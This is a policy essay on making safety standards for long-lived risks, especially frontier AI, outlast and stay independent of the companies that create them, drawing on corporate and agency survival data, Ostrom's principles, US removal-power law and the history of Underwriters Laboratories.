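# Keeping Safety Standards for Long-Lived Technological Risks Independent of the Companies That Create Them

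## Long-lived risks and the limits of company commitments

Some technologies create dangers that outlast the companies that build them. Spent reactor fuel stays hazardous long after the utility that used it has closed, and copies of an AI model can keep circulating after its developer has changed course or gone out of business. Governments, professions and companies have therefore looked for ways to make safety rules outlast the firms they constrain and to keep those firms from controlling the rules. The problem now comes up most often with frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, but it is much older than AI. People who worked on steam boilers, electrical goods, company accounts and the internet's address system all faced versions of it.

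A transformative technology is one that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did, for good or ill. A long-horizon risk is one that someone must watch or manage for decades or longer, often beyond the life of the firm that created it. A technology can produce such a risk without being transformative, as nuclear power has done. A standard is a written requirement that someone can use to check a product, a process or an organisation. An oversight body is an organisation that checks whether firms meet a standard and can report or act on the result.

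A decision-maker is independent of a particular party if it can decide against that party's interest without the party being able to punish or replace it. An inspector whom the inspected company can dismiss is not independent of that company. A testing laboratory that relies on one foundation's grants may be independent of industry but not of the foundation, because it may hesitate to publish findings the foundation would dislike. Independence from government is a separate matter. The Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues that since the US Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House. If so, a federal AI regulator could be independent of every developer and still have no independence from the president.

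Endurance is an institution's ability to keep doing its task after its founders, first funders or operators are gone. It does not guarantee independence. An oversight body can survive for a century while captured, meaning the industry it should constrain has distorted its standards or judgements.

### Risks that run longer than plans

Nuclear waste is the clearest example of this mismatch in time scales. Plutonium-239, one component of spent fuel, takes about 24,000 years to lose half its radioactivity. The US government's radiation limits for the repository it planned at Yucca Mountain in Nevada cover a million years, whereas a US reactor's first operating licence runs for 40 years. Many countries make operators pay into waste funds while their reactors still earn money.

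Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting slightly more sunlight back into space. In the most studied version, aircraft would spray reflective particles into the stratosphere. The particles fall out within a year or two, so the flights would have to continue, while much of the carbon dioxide whose warming they mask stays in the air for centuries. If the operator stopped abruptly because of a bankruptcy, a war or a change of government, most of the masked warming would return within a decade or two, leaving farmers and ecosystems little time to adapt. A slow phase-out would avoid this sudden warming, but otherwise safety depends on the flights continuing, whereas safety rules usually restrict an activity. A reserve fleet that could take over within months would also help, but somebody would have to own it and pay for it through decades of disuse.

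The horizon is harder to state for advanced AI. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can run the model. Once a thief or the developer has put the weights on the internet, nobody can recall them, so that risk has no natural end. The developers' plans, however, change within months. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the safety policy of the company that makes the Claude models, lists nine versions since September 2023, five of them from 2026. In explaining its February 2026 rewrite of the policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that laboratory studies of whether its models add to biological risk take so long that more powerful models are available before the studies finish.

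### The commitment problem

A company can make a safety promise sincerely and still break it, because the best plan to announce today may no longer be the best plan to carry out when the time comes. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described this problem for governments in their 1977 paper *Rules Rather than Discretion*. In one of their examples, a government does best to announce that it will never build flood defences on a flood plain, so that nobody builds houses there. Once there are houses on the plain, however, the government does best to protect them, and people build because they foresee this.

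The same structure fits an AI developer. In period 1 the company promises to hold back any model that fails a danger test. If regulators, customers and recruits believe it, their trust is worth 5 to the company; if they do not, it gets 0. In period 2 a model fails the test. Holding the model back earns 0. Releasing it earns 3, after subtracting the lawsuits and the loss of reputation that the company expects. (The figures are invented for illustration.)

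| What happens | Period 1 | Period 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders believe the promise, company keeps it | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Outsiders believe the promise, company breaks it | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Outsiders do not believe the promise, company releases | 0 | 3 | 3 |

By period 2 the company has already received its 5 and cannot lose it. Keeping the promise would add 0 and releasing the model would add 3, so it releases the model. This gives it a total of 8, but only while people can still be fooled. Outsiders who can predict the release do not believe the promise, so the company ends up with 3, less than the 5 it would have received from a promise it could not break.

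Now suppose that an outside body charges a penalty of 4 for breaking the promise. Releasing the model would then earn the company −1, compared with 0 for holding it back, so the company holds it back. Outsiders expect this and believe the promise from the start, so the company collects its 5. It has gained by giving up some of its freedom. This can fail if a competitor has already released a similar model, because the company may lose customers by holding back and earn, say, −4 instead of 0. Releasing still earns −1 after the penalty, which is now the better option, and only a penalty above 7 would stop it. These payoffs do not include the harm to everyone else, because the company does not bear most of it.

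Reputation gives companies some reason to keep their promises. A company that expects to make many promises over many years loses more by breaking one, though this matters less if its managers think the next two years will decide who wins the market. Breaking a promise is also sometimes justified, for example when the test it relies on to measure danger turns out to be flawed. But a company will publish much the same explanation whether its reason is good or merely convenient, and outsiders who cannot see the evidence cannot tell which it is.

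### How company commitments end

A safety commitment can end because the company changes its product plans, a competitor moves first, or the company changes owners or fails. Changed plans and pressure from competitors have both affected AI developers' safety frameworks in recent years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes these frameworks as developers' plans for evaluating, monitoring and controlling their most advanced models. At least 12 companies had published or announced one by November 2025, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, and many of the measures in them are voluntary.

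OpenAI revised its safety framework on 15 April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk", but would now consider releasing "high risk" models once it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the dangers. The old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so the change is smaller than it sounds. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the risks that the framework tracks, and now handles political manipulation through its usage rules.

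A month later, on 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote about its ASL-3 security standard, a set of protections against the theft of models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. The standard no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called the revision minor and argued that misuse would more likely come from many users getting around a model's restrictions than from an employee stealing the model. That may well be right, but Anthropic put its ASL-3 safeguards into force that same month, so it narrowed the requirement just as it came due, without needing anyone outside the company to agree.

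Developers do not always announce such changes clearly. *Silent Revision* (2026), which compares successive versions of these frameworks, records that one developer changed its rule for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" and listed the change in its changelog. In another case, a developer weakened a commitment on outside evaluation, and neither the changelog nor the accompanying post mentioned external access.

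OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has a section on "marginal risk", which covers the release of a dangerously capable system by another developer without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can confirm such a release, "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". The company set three conditions: it must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions are real limits, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them, and the third requires less of OpenAI if the other developer becomes less careful.

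OpenAI was not alone in this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's policy at the time, which stated that "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if competitors lacked equivalent ones. Meta's threshold applied only to a model that "would uniquely enable" a threat scenario, so Meta's model could fall below the threshold if a rival released an equally dangerous one. Google DeepMind wrote in the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* that certain safeguards would protect society "only if all relevant organisations provide similar levels of protection". This statement concerns effectiveness and does not permit weaker safeguards, but it rests on the same reasoning. When developers set their standards by comparison with one another, one company's lower standard becomes part of the baseline for all of them. The Frontier Model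 Forum, an industry body, has replied that fixed thresholds could put a developer at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training a model that crossed a danger threshold unless it could be sure the model was safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and a board member who preferred flexibility to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would later want to steer towards the sirens. A safety commitment is meant to bind a company in the same way, before it is tempted to change course, and the board member was arguing against being bound.

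Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4 of July 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from its recommendations for the whole industry, about which it wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In an appendix, Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model, where safety requires it, in two situations: when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and when it has strong evidence that all competitors who have or will soon have one can make a strong case for safety. When a close rival has weak safeguards, which is when the temptation to proceed is greatest, Anthropic does not promise to delay but says it would "strongly consider pausing".

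Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops and the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. The research organisation GovAI had a "rather negative" first reaction, but its review, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, also points out that the company did not lower any of its existing protections and added published risk reports.

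Companies do not always give way to competition. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened. This suggests that a developer can slow itself down without investors necessarily punishing it, though one morning's trading is weak evidence. The delay was also the company's own choice, so the company can end it.

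**The company changes hands or fails.** A sale or bankruptcy can end a commitment. A voluntary framework is company policy, so a new owner can replace it. In a bankruptcy, the administrator's main task is to raise money for creditors, and a trained model is one of the assets. It is hard to say who could bring a claim for a broken safety promise, as a supplier can for an unpaid bill. Drafting the commitment better does little to solve these problems, and few companies last as long as the risks of nuclear waste or solar geoengineering.

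### The case for leaving standards with firms

Developers know their own systems best, and they can change a rule in weeks. The first version of Anthropic's policy required tests every three months. In October 2024 the company lengthened the interval to six months after finding that testing so often reduced the quality of the tests. A legislature would have taken far longer to notice and fix the problem. Anthropic also says the policy led it to build better classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content.

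Company standards can spread through competition too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls this a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and finds that those companies then take more interest in that practice. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one. Amodei concedes that the method works best for the leading company, but that being ahead also accelerates the field.

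Public rules have often followed company practice. Anthropic says the voluntary frameworks helped to inform measures including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish such a framework and to report serious incidents within 15 days. Gadinis goes further and claims that the EU's AI Act copied the firms' own regime "almost intact". That is too strong for the Act as a whole, whose rules for high-risk systems draw heavily on older European product-safety law, but it fits the code of practice fairly well. His better evidence is the experience firms accumulate. Microsoft has handled more than 1,900 cases in its internal review of sensitive uses since 2019, and once refused to put real-time facial recognition on police body cameras.

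These are good reasons to let firms draft standards, but they do not solve the problem of period 2, when the rule starts to cost money and the company that wrote it can rewrite it. Gadinis himself says that companies cannot build independent checks on whether they followed their own process. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) observes that outside evaluators can look and warn but cannot stop anything, and that each company can slow only its own pace. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compared six arrangements for governing AI and judged that voluntary commitments had the weakest institutional design, even though in practice they govern the most capable systems. This is one analyst's assessment, but the developers' own statements are consistent with it. Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue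 for the safety of their systems and whether those arguments are adequate, and in November 2026 Amodei called for legislation that would include outside testing and auditing.

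## How long organisations last

Moving safety standards from companies to other bodies helps only if those bodies last longer. Researchers have counted births and deaths among listed companies, US government agencies and intergovernmental organisations (bodies that at least three states create by treaty and run through a permanent secretariat). Public bodies seem to last longer than companies on average, but the studies define death differently and reach different conclusions about what keeps an organisation alive.

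### Listed companies

Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues followed more than 25,000 companies on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009 in *The mortality of companies* (2015). They dated a company's birth to the first year it reported sales in Compustat, a commercial database of company accounts, and its death to the year it stopped reporting them. The half-life, the time it takes for half of a group of companies to disappear, was about a decade. The lowest estimate, 7 years, omits companies still alive when the data ended, so it gives too much weight to short lives. Three methods that include them gave between 10.5 and 12 years. The risk of death varied little between business sectors and hardly depended on a company's age.

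Mergers and acquisitions account for 45% of these deaths, and bankruptcy and liquidation together for 8%. If mergers and acquisitions are excluded, the same data imply a half-life of roughly 19 years. But a merger can threaten a safety commitment as much as a bankruptcy can, since the new owner may drop it.

If the risk of death is the same every year, the share of companies that survive to year *t* is

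S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where *h* is the half-life. Every *h* years the number of survivors halves. With a half-life of 10.5 years, 30 years contain 2.86 halvings, which leaves 14% of the companies. The table gives the results for other half-lives and periods.

| Half-life | Alive after 30 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 years (lowest estimate) | 5% | 0.7% | 0.005% |
| 10.5 years | 14% | 4% | 0.1% |
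| 12 years (highest estimate) | 18% | 6% | 0.3% |
| 19 years (mergers left out) | 33% | 16% | 3% |

Small differences in the half-life lead to large differences in predicted survival over long periods. The predictions for half-lives of 7 and 12 years differ by a factor of less than four at 30 years and about 60 at 100 years, so the last column is reliable only to an order of magnitude. British data give some support to the middle of the range. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Corporate Darwinism* reports that 19 of 1,513 UK companies, or 1.26%, survived the 70 years from 1948, compared with the 1.0% that the formula predicts for a half-life of 10.5 years.

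The assumption of a constant risk fails in several places. Fewer listed companies die in their first few years than the formula predicts, perhaps because the money they raised when they listed keeps them going. Companies that start larger also live longer. The curve that Daepp and colleagues fitted to get the 10.5-year figure levels off with 7.5% of companies still alive. At 50 years it gives about 10% survival, compared with 4% from the simple formula, though some of that difference may come from the database, which records almost no deaths before 1975. *On the Mortality of Companies* (2022) treats early and mature mortality as different in form. The formula also averages out the effects of recessions and wars, which end many organisations at once.

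Given this evidence, a sensible starting assumption for a rule that has to work for 50 years is that most of the companies it covers at the start will be gone by the end. The evidence doesn't predict the fate of a particular AI developer, which may be far larger than the average listed company or may not be listed at all.

### Government agencies

In his 1976 book *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, the political scientist Herbert Kaufman found that of 175 agencies in the US executive branch in 1923, 148 (85%) still existed in 1973. At a constant risk of closure, that would mean a half-life of about 200 years. Kaufman thought agencies lasted partly because their staff worked hard to keep them going. Later writers often cited the book for the claim that government agencies hardly ever die.

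David Lewis challenged that claim in *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002). He found that 62% of the agencies the US government created between 1946 and 1997 had ended by the close of that period. Much of the disagreement comes from sampling. Kaufman compared two snapshots, so he missed agencies that opened and closed between them, such as the Civilian Conservation Corps (1933–1942). Many of his 1923 agencies had also already survived their riskiest early years. Lewis followed agencies from their creation, so his figure is the better guide to the prospects of a new agency, while Kaufman's is more useful for one that is already well established.

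Lewis also found that an agency is more likely to end when its political opponents gain power. In later work, he found that agencies better insulated from the president, for example by fixed terms for their leaders, lasted longer. Independence from government and endurance therefore seem to support each other, though his data predate *Trump v. Slaughter*.

### Intergovernmental organisations

*What kills international organisations?* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2021) counts 561 intergovernmental organisations created between 1815 and 2006, of which 216, or about 39%, had since ended. Those that ended lasted an average of only 23 years. Their tasks often continued, however. An earlier version of the dataset lists 218 ended organisations, of which states replaced 61 with a successor and merged 40 with or into other bodies.

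In *The Death of Major International Organizations*, Dijkstra and Debre (2022) used a different dataset and their own coding, and found a lower death rate of 26% (140 of 534 organisations). Only 10% of major organisations, meaning those with a large membership, strong institutions or a substantial staff, had died, compared with 33% of minor ones.

In *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, Debre and Dijkstra (2020) followed a sample of 150 organisations from 1815 to 2014. By the end, 36 had died, 16 had been replaced by a successor, 9 had become part of another organisation and 89 were still alive. The median survival time was about 65 years, six times the half-life of a listed company. The risk of dying was highest in the first 20 to 30 years, so the constant-risk formula does not suit these organisations either. A new organisation's prospects are worse than the median suggests,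 and the prospects of one that has reached 50 are better.

The clearest predictor of survival in that sample was a secretariat of more than 50 people. Organisations with secretariats that large had between about a tenth and a quarter of the risk of death of those with smaller ones, depending on the statistical model. Only four large ones died. Three of them, the League of Nations, the Rhineland Commission and the Soviet bloc's trade organisation Comecon, ended after upheavals such as the Second World War and the end of the Cold War. The fourth, the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics, faced a rapidly changing policy area and competition from UNESCO, which is closer to the position an AI oversight body would be in.

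A large staff can broker compromises between member states, find new tasks and lobby against closure. But states may also give large staffs to organisations they already intend to keep, in which case hiring more people would not protect a weak organisation from closure. Debre and Dijkstra leave open which explanation is right.

The study found almost no evidence for its hypothesis that flexible treaties help an organisation adapt and survive. Withdrawal provisions, amendment provisions and loosely worded mandates made no measurable difference. An amendment clause allows members to change an organisation, but they still have to agree on the change. Majority voting was a partial exception, as organisations that used it were at greater risk of ending in their early years and at lower risk later.

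**Membership.** Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that organisations with more members were less likely to end, but cautioned that successful organisations also attract members. Worldwide membership also seems to help, presumably because members outside a region in crisis still need the organisation. In the smaller sample of 150, the number of members had no significant effect on whether an organisation ended, and members whose views diverged were more likely to replace their organisation with a new one. A varied membership may therefore protect an organisation's task better than it protects the organisation itself.

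The two studies differ most on outside shocks. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that shocks have been a leading immediate cause of organisations' deaths since 1815, especially among those that are new, small or without a central structure. Debre and Dijkstra found no significant effect from wars between members or from falling incomes. They were partly measuring different things, since she looked at upheavals of the whole international system and they looked at each organisation's members year by year. In both accounts, small organisations are the most exposed.

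Of 47 intergovernmental organisations that existed in 1914, 31 survived the First World War and were still working after 1929. The survivors had on average twice as many members as the others, and many did technical work, such as the bodies now called the International Telecommunication Union and the Universal Postal Union. Over the whole two centuries, security organisations were more than twice as likely to end as technical ones. This is encouraging for standards bodies, but one that sets limits on frontier AI models might face the politics of a security organisation even if its work looks technical on paper, because those limits could threaten a government's military position in a way that postal rates rarely do.

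**Economic crises.** Among 448 intergovernmental organisations between 1970 and 2014, those whose members had more currency, banking and debt crises tended to last longer. The estimated chance of reaching 60 years was 86% where members had no crises and 97% where they had six or seven a year in total. The effect appeared in organisations with an economic mandate, whose help members need in a crisis, but not in security, social or technical ones. A safety body should therefore not count on economic crises to help it last.

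An international organisation usually survives when a member leaves. In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) examined 532 organisations from 1909 onwards and found that withdrawals in general did not raise the risk of death, but the departure of a founding member did. The departure of an economically powerful member was associated with survival, often because the organisation reformed or the member came back. Their policy brief *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (2026) counts 488 exits since 1914 and describes them as often temporary. If the United States left an international AI body that it had helped to found, these findings would give conflicting predictions about the body's survival, because the United States would be both a founder and an economic power.

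### Organisations that survive and do little

All of these studies record whether an organisation still exists, not whether it still does its task. Research by the political scientist Julia Gray, which Dijkstra and Debre summarise, found that only about half of international economic organisations since 1950 were functioning. About 10% were essentially dead, and 38% were "zombies", which continued to operate without making progress on their mandates. Roughly two in five of the surviving organisations were therefore zombies. The functioning ones tended to have secretariats that could attract good staff and make policy on their own authority.

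A stagnant, or "zombie", organisation can recover. The Arab Maghreb Union, a North African regional body, stopped holding meetings in 1994 and resumed its activities in 2012. In a more recent policy brief for the United Nations University, Gray proposes comparing an organisation's meetings and activities with its own past record to distinguish stagnation from change and from decline. For a safety body, this would mean counting inspections, published findings and revised standards. Money alone does not prevent stagnation, since an endowment can keep an office open even if its staff carry out no inspections. Activity counts also do not reveal capture, because a captured inspectorate may still carry out many inspections.

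### Survivorship bias

People who design lasting institutions like to study famous old ones, but that sample leaves out the failures, so a feature the survivors share may have had nothing to do with their survival. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there were 1,000 oversight bodies in 1850, 900 with a royal charter and 100 without, and that 10% of each group lasted until today. A historian who looked only at the survivors would find 90 with charters and 10 without, and might conclude that charters make institutions last, even though they made no difference.

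Some organisations also reach old age by chance, because there are so many of them. Daepp and colleagues calculated that if there were 100 million companies in the world and each faced a constant risk of death of about 10% a year, some 4,500 would still reach the age of 100. Any habits those 4,500 shared would not explain their survival. The same calculation predicts that no company would reach 200, but some have. The Japanese builder Kongo Gumi, often named as the oldest, dated from 578 and went into liquidation in 2006. Some companies must therefore face a lower risk than others, but we cannot tell why from a list of old companies.

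Studies of how long organisations last should compare survivors with similar organisations that did not last. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni criticises research on NATO's survival after the Cold War for rarely looking at alliances that dissolved once the threat had gone. The Warsaw Pact is an obvious one to compare. For long-term risks, the comparison group has to include the offices for future generations that governments have abolished.

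### Ostrom's design principles

The political economist Elinor Ostrom made this kind of comparison for commons, resources such as pastures, fisheries and irrigation water that many people use and any of them can deplete. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she studied arrangements that had lasted for between 100 and more than 1,000 years in Switzerland, Japan, Spain and the Philippines, then set them against fragile and failed ones elsewhere. She drew out eight principles that the lasting arrangements had in common and the failures mostly lacked:

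1. It is clear who may use the resource and where its boundaries lie.
2. The rules fit local conditions, and what people may take is in proportion to what they contribute.
3. Most of the people whom the rules affect can take part in changing them.
4. Monitors watch the resource and the users, and are either users themselves or answer to them.
5. Penalties start small and rise with repeated or serious violations.
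6. Users and officials can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. Governments respect the users' right to make their own rules.
8. In larger systems, local bodies sit within wider ones, each with its own tasks.

In the Swiss village of Törbel, a 1517 rule allowed villagers to send only as many cows to the summer pasture as they could feed through the winter. This tied each family's use of the pasture to something neighbours could see and count. A local official fined those who exceeded their quota and kept half of each fine, which gave him a reason to look for violations.

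Later tests have mostly supported the principles. In 2010 Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 studies and found the principles well supported, but proposed splitting three of them in two. The first, for example, combines boundaries around the users with boundaries around the resource, and a community can have one without the other. In 2016 Jacopo Baggio and colleagues compared 69 cases of irrigation, fishing and forestry and found that the combination of principles needed for success depended on the resource. Clear limits on who may join mattered more where the resource moves, as fish do, and monitoring mattered more where it stays put. Rules that fitted local conditions and shared costs in proportion to benefits were important in every setting. Most of this evidence is about how well communities managed a resource, which is related to how long their institutions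 last but not the same.

The principles need care when applied to companies that create long-term risks. A Törbel farmer who overgrazed the pasture damaged his own livelihood along with his neighbours', so it made sense for the farmers to write the rules and oversee the monitor. An AI developer or the owner of a nuclear plant would bear only a small part of the harm from a disaster. If the third and fourth principles applied to the companies alone, the companies would write their own rules and choose their own inspectors. The rules also affect the public, so the public would need a say in them and monitors who answer to it. Penalties that rise by steps are easier to apply to companies, because an inspector who can only shut a company down will hesitate to do so for a first or minor breach.

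## Choosing a legal form: agency, association, trust or treaty

Monitors who answer to the public need an employer, and its legal form largely determines who can change its purpose, who can close it and who gets its assets. The main choices are a government agency, a private non-profit association, a charitable trust or foundation, a treaty organisation, and a control body inside the company that creates the risk. The table gives the usual rules, though national law and individual charters differ.

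| Form | Who can change its purpose | Who can dissolve it | What happens to its assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agency | The legislature, or ministers if no statute created it | The same | They return to the state or pass to a successor agency |
| Non-profit association | Its members or board, under its own bylaws | Its members or board | A charity's assets must go to another charitable purpose; a trade association can sometimes share them among its members |
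| Charitable trust or foundation | Usually a court, and only on narrow grounds | A court, or the trustees if the founding deed allows it | They stay committed to charity |
| Treaty organisation | Its member states, by amending the treaty | Its member states together | Members divide them or pass them to a successor |
| Control body inside a company | Whoever can amend the company's charter or the body's own rules | The same people, or a bankruptcy | It may own nothing except a special share |

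### Government agencies in the United States

An agency can make binding rules and punish companies that break them, which a private body cannot do without a government's help, but elected politicians control the agency. For about ninety years Congress limited that control by creating commissions whose members had removal protection, meaning the president could dismiss them only for stated causes. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, had five commissioners who served seven-year terms and whom the president could remove only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) the Supreme Court upheld this rule, reasoning that the FTC's work resembled that of a legislature and a court and involved no executive power.

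In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. He cited none of the three statutory causes for removal. Slaughter sued, and on 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled against her by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*, overruling *Humphrey's Executor*. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, that officials who use this power act on his behalf, and that he can answer to the public for them only if he can remove them. In the Court's view, the FTC uses executive power when it writes binding regulations, decides cases itself and sues companies. Slaughter argued that Congress had relied on the old rule when it created insulated agencies. The Court replied that the insulation was "precisely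 the problem", since agencies that escape the president's control often become more subservient to Congress.

The Court treated the Federal Reserve differently on the same day. In *Trump v. Cook*, the justices voted five to four to keep Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, in office while her lawsuit continues. Trump had tried to remove her in August 2025 over alleged false statements on mortgage documents. According to the law firm Paul Weiss's summary of the ruling, "cause" has to mean unfitness for the post, and a president cannot use it to get a more congenial governor. Cook should also have received an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline. The majority held that the Fed's removal protection is constitutional because the Fed follows the First and Second Banks of the United States, which early Congresses also kept out of the president's control. The Court has not decided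 whether the mortgage allegations would justify removing Cook.

A technology regulator could hardly use the same exception, because it has no eighteenth-century predecessor. Congress could not solve this by placing AI oversight inside the Fed. Jones Day's *SCOTUS*, another law firm's summary, quotes the Court as saying that Congress may not give the Fed regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy".

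*Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) suggests that Congress could still require a quorum or a supermajority before a commission acts. Suppose a five-member AI commission has three members from the president's party and needs four votes to change a safety standard. The president's party could not weaken the standard without persuading a member from the other side. But if the president dismissed the other two members, the commission could not change or enforce anything that needed four votes. Such rules make an agency harder to misuse, but the Research Service warns that they may also leave it unable to act quickly, or at all. They therefore suit a body whose existing standards are worth keeping better than one that has to respond quickly to new models.

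Congress could also create a body without executive power. The Court said that not every office Congress creates has such power, and cited *Buckley v. Valeo*, a 1976 case that allowed officials outside the president's control to gather information and investigate on behalf of Congress. The head of a national laboratory that tested AI models with their developers' consent and published the results would have a fair chance of keeping removal protection, but would probably lose it if the laboratory could also order a developer to withhold a model. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, already operates without executive power. Its head serves a 15-year term and cannot enforce the law because the president cannot dismiss him. Gadinis's claim that every federal agency except the Fed answers to the White House is therefore about right for agencies that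 regulate companies, but too broad for those that only investigate and report.

The ruling concerns only the federal executive, so a state could protect the head of its own AI regulator from dismissal. However, Congress could pass a law that overrides the state's rules.

The decision ended a legal protection, dating from 1935, that was meant to keep these agencies' powers at a distance from the president, but it left in place the powers Congress had granted them. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, questioned whether Congress would have given the agencies so much authority had it known that the president would control them. He expects the president to veto a bill that takes some of it back, so Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override him.

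### An institute without a statute

The UK AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the British government, began with less legal protection than the FTC had. Ministers set it up quickly in November 2023, without an Act of Parliament, by turning a taskforce only a few months old into part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In November 2024 the technology secretary said the government would legislate to make the institute an independent statutory body, but by the end of 2025 it had not introduced a bill. The institute was still part of the department, with no legal personality of its own and no power to compel a developer to hand over a model.

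Ministers can therefore change the purpose of the UK AI Security Institute without a vote in Parliament. They did so in February 2025, when they changed its name from the AI Safety Institute and announced that it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications and not work on bias or freedom of speech. The US Commerce Department made a similar change four months later, when it renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

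If the British institute were established by statute, a minister who wanted to close it would have to ask Parliament first. This protection would be worth having, mainly because it would give opponents time and a public occasion to object, but it would be limited because the government normally has a majority in the House of Commons. An institute within a department can also change its research programme as quickly as the technology changes, which is an advantage over a protected body.

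### Underwriters Laboratories

A private association avoids dependence on a president or minister, but it has to find its own money and persuade others to follow its standards. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), the American product-testing organisation, has done both since 1894. Its founder, William Henry Merrill, was a young electrical engineer working for an association of fire insurers in Boston. According to UL's authorised history, *Engineering Progress* (2016), he urged the association to test electrical equipment before it went on sale, but it refused. Insurers in Chicago then hired him to inspect the wiring at the 1893 World's Fair, where miles of untried electrical connections ran through flammable plaster buildings. He found backers for his idea there.

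He started with two employees and $350 of equipment in a room above a fire patrol station, as UL Research Institutes' *Our History* recounts, and carried out the first test on 24 March 1894. Two regional insurers' organisations provided the money. Insurers paid for the fires that bad wiring caused, so they had a reason to want strict tests. Their support gave the laboratory some independence from the manufacturers whose goods it judged, although *Engineering Progress* records that some electrical manufacturers also backed the new bureau. Insurers later helped to enforce the standards by asking for approved equipment.

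Underwriters Laboratories (UL) incorporated in 1901 and worked as a non-profit for most of the next century. In 1937 it set up a research division to work on problems of general interest that no single client would pay for. Its non-profit status did not make it a charity under the law, and in 1943 a federal appeals court refused it a tax exemption because its testing mainly served the insurers and manufacturers who used it. In 1954 Congress added "testing for public safety" to the purposes that qualify for exemption.

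UL moved its testing business into a for-profit subsidiary in 2012. It later announced a $1.8 billion commitment to public safety and created a second non-profit to write standards. The present names date from June 2022, according to the timeline in UL Standards & Engagement's *About Us*. UL Research Institutes does research, UL Standards & Engagement writes the standards, and UL Solutions tests and certifies products for a fee. UL Solutions listed on the New York Stock Exchange in April 2024. UL Standards & Engagement sold almost $950 million of its UL Solutions shares and kept shares with ten votes each, which left it with nearly all the votes.

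Under this arrangement, outside investors in UL Solutions have no vote on what a standard requires. If a customer sues over a faulty certificate, the claim falls first on the company and cannot reach the non-profits' other assets. The proceeds of the share sale are invested and can pay for research even if the testing company later declines.

The organisation that writes the standards has a conflict of interest because it also owns most of a company that earns money by testing against them. In March 2023, for example, New York City required electric bicycles and scooters to be certified to UL standards. There was a good case for the law, since battery fires were killing people in the city, and other accredited laboratories can do the tests. But a standards body that owns much of a testing company gains when a law makes its tests compulsory, whether or not they are worth their cost. It could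 remove the conflict by selling all its shares, but it would then lose control of the company that most people associate with the UL mark, and investors who want growth could press that company to please the manufacturers who pay it.

### Charitable trusts and foundations

An association's members can usually vote to change its purpose. A charitable trust's money is harder to redirect, because the founder's deed fixes the purpose and the trustees must follow it. To change it, they generally have to persuade a court that the original purpose has become impossible or impractical. If they ignore the purpose, the attorney general can take them to court.

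In 1975 Beryl Buck, a widow in Marin County, north of San Francisco, left oil shares worth about $10 million for the county's needy and other charitable purposes there. The shares were soon worth hundreds of millions, and Marin was one of the richest counties in the United States, so the foundation that managed the money asked a court to let it spend some in poorer places nearby. The court refused in 1986 because the money could still be spent usefully in Marin, and the judge did not accept that it had to do the most good possible.

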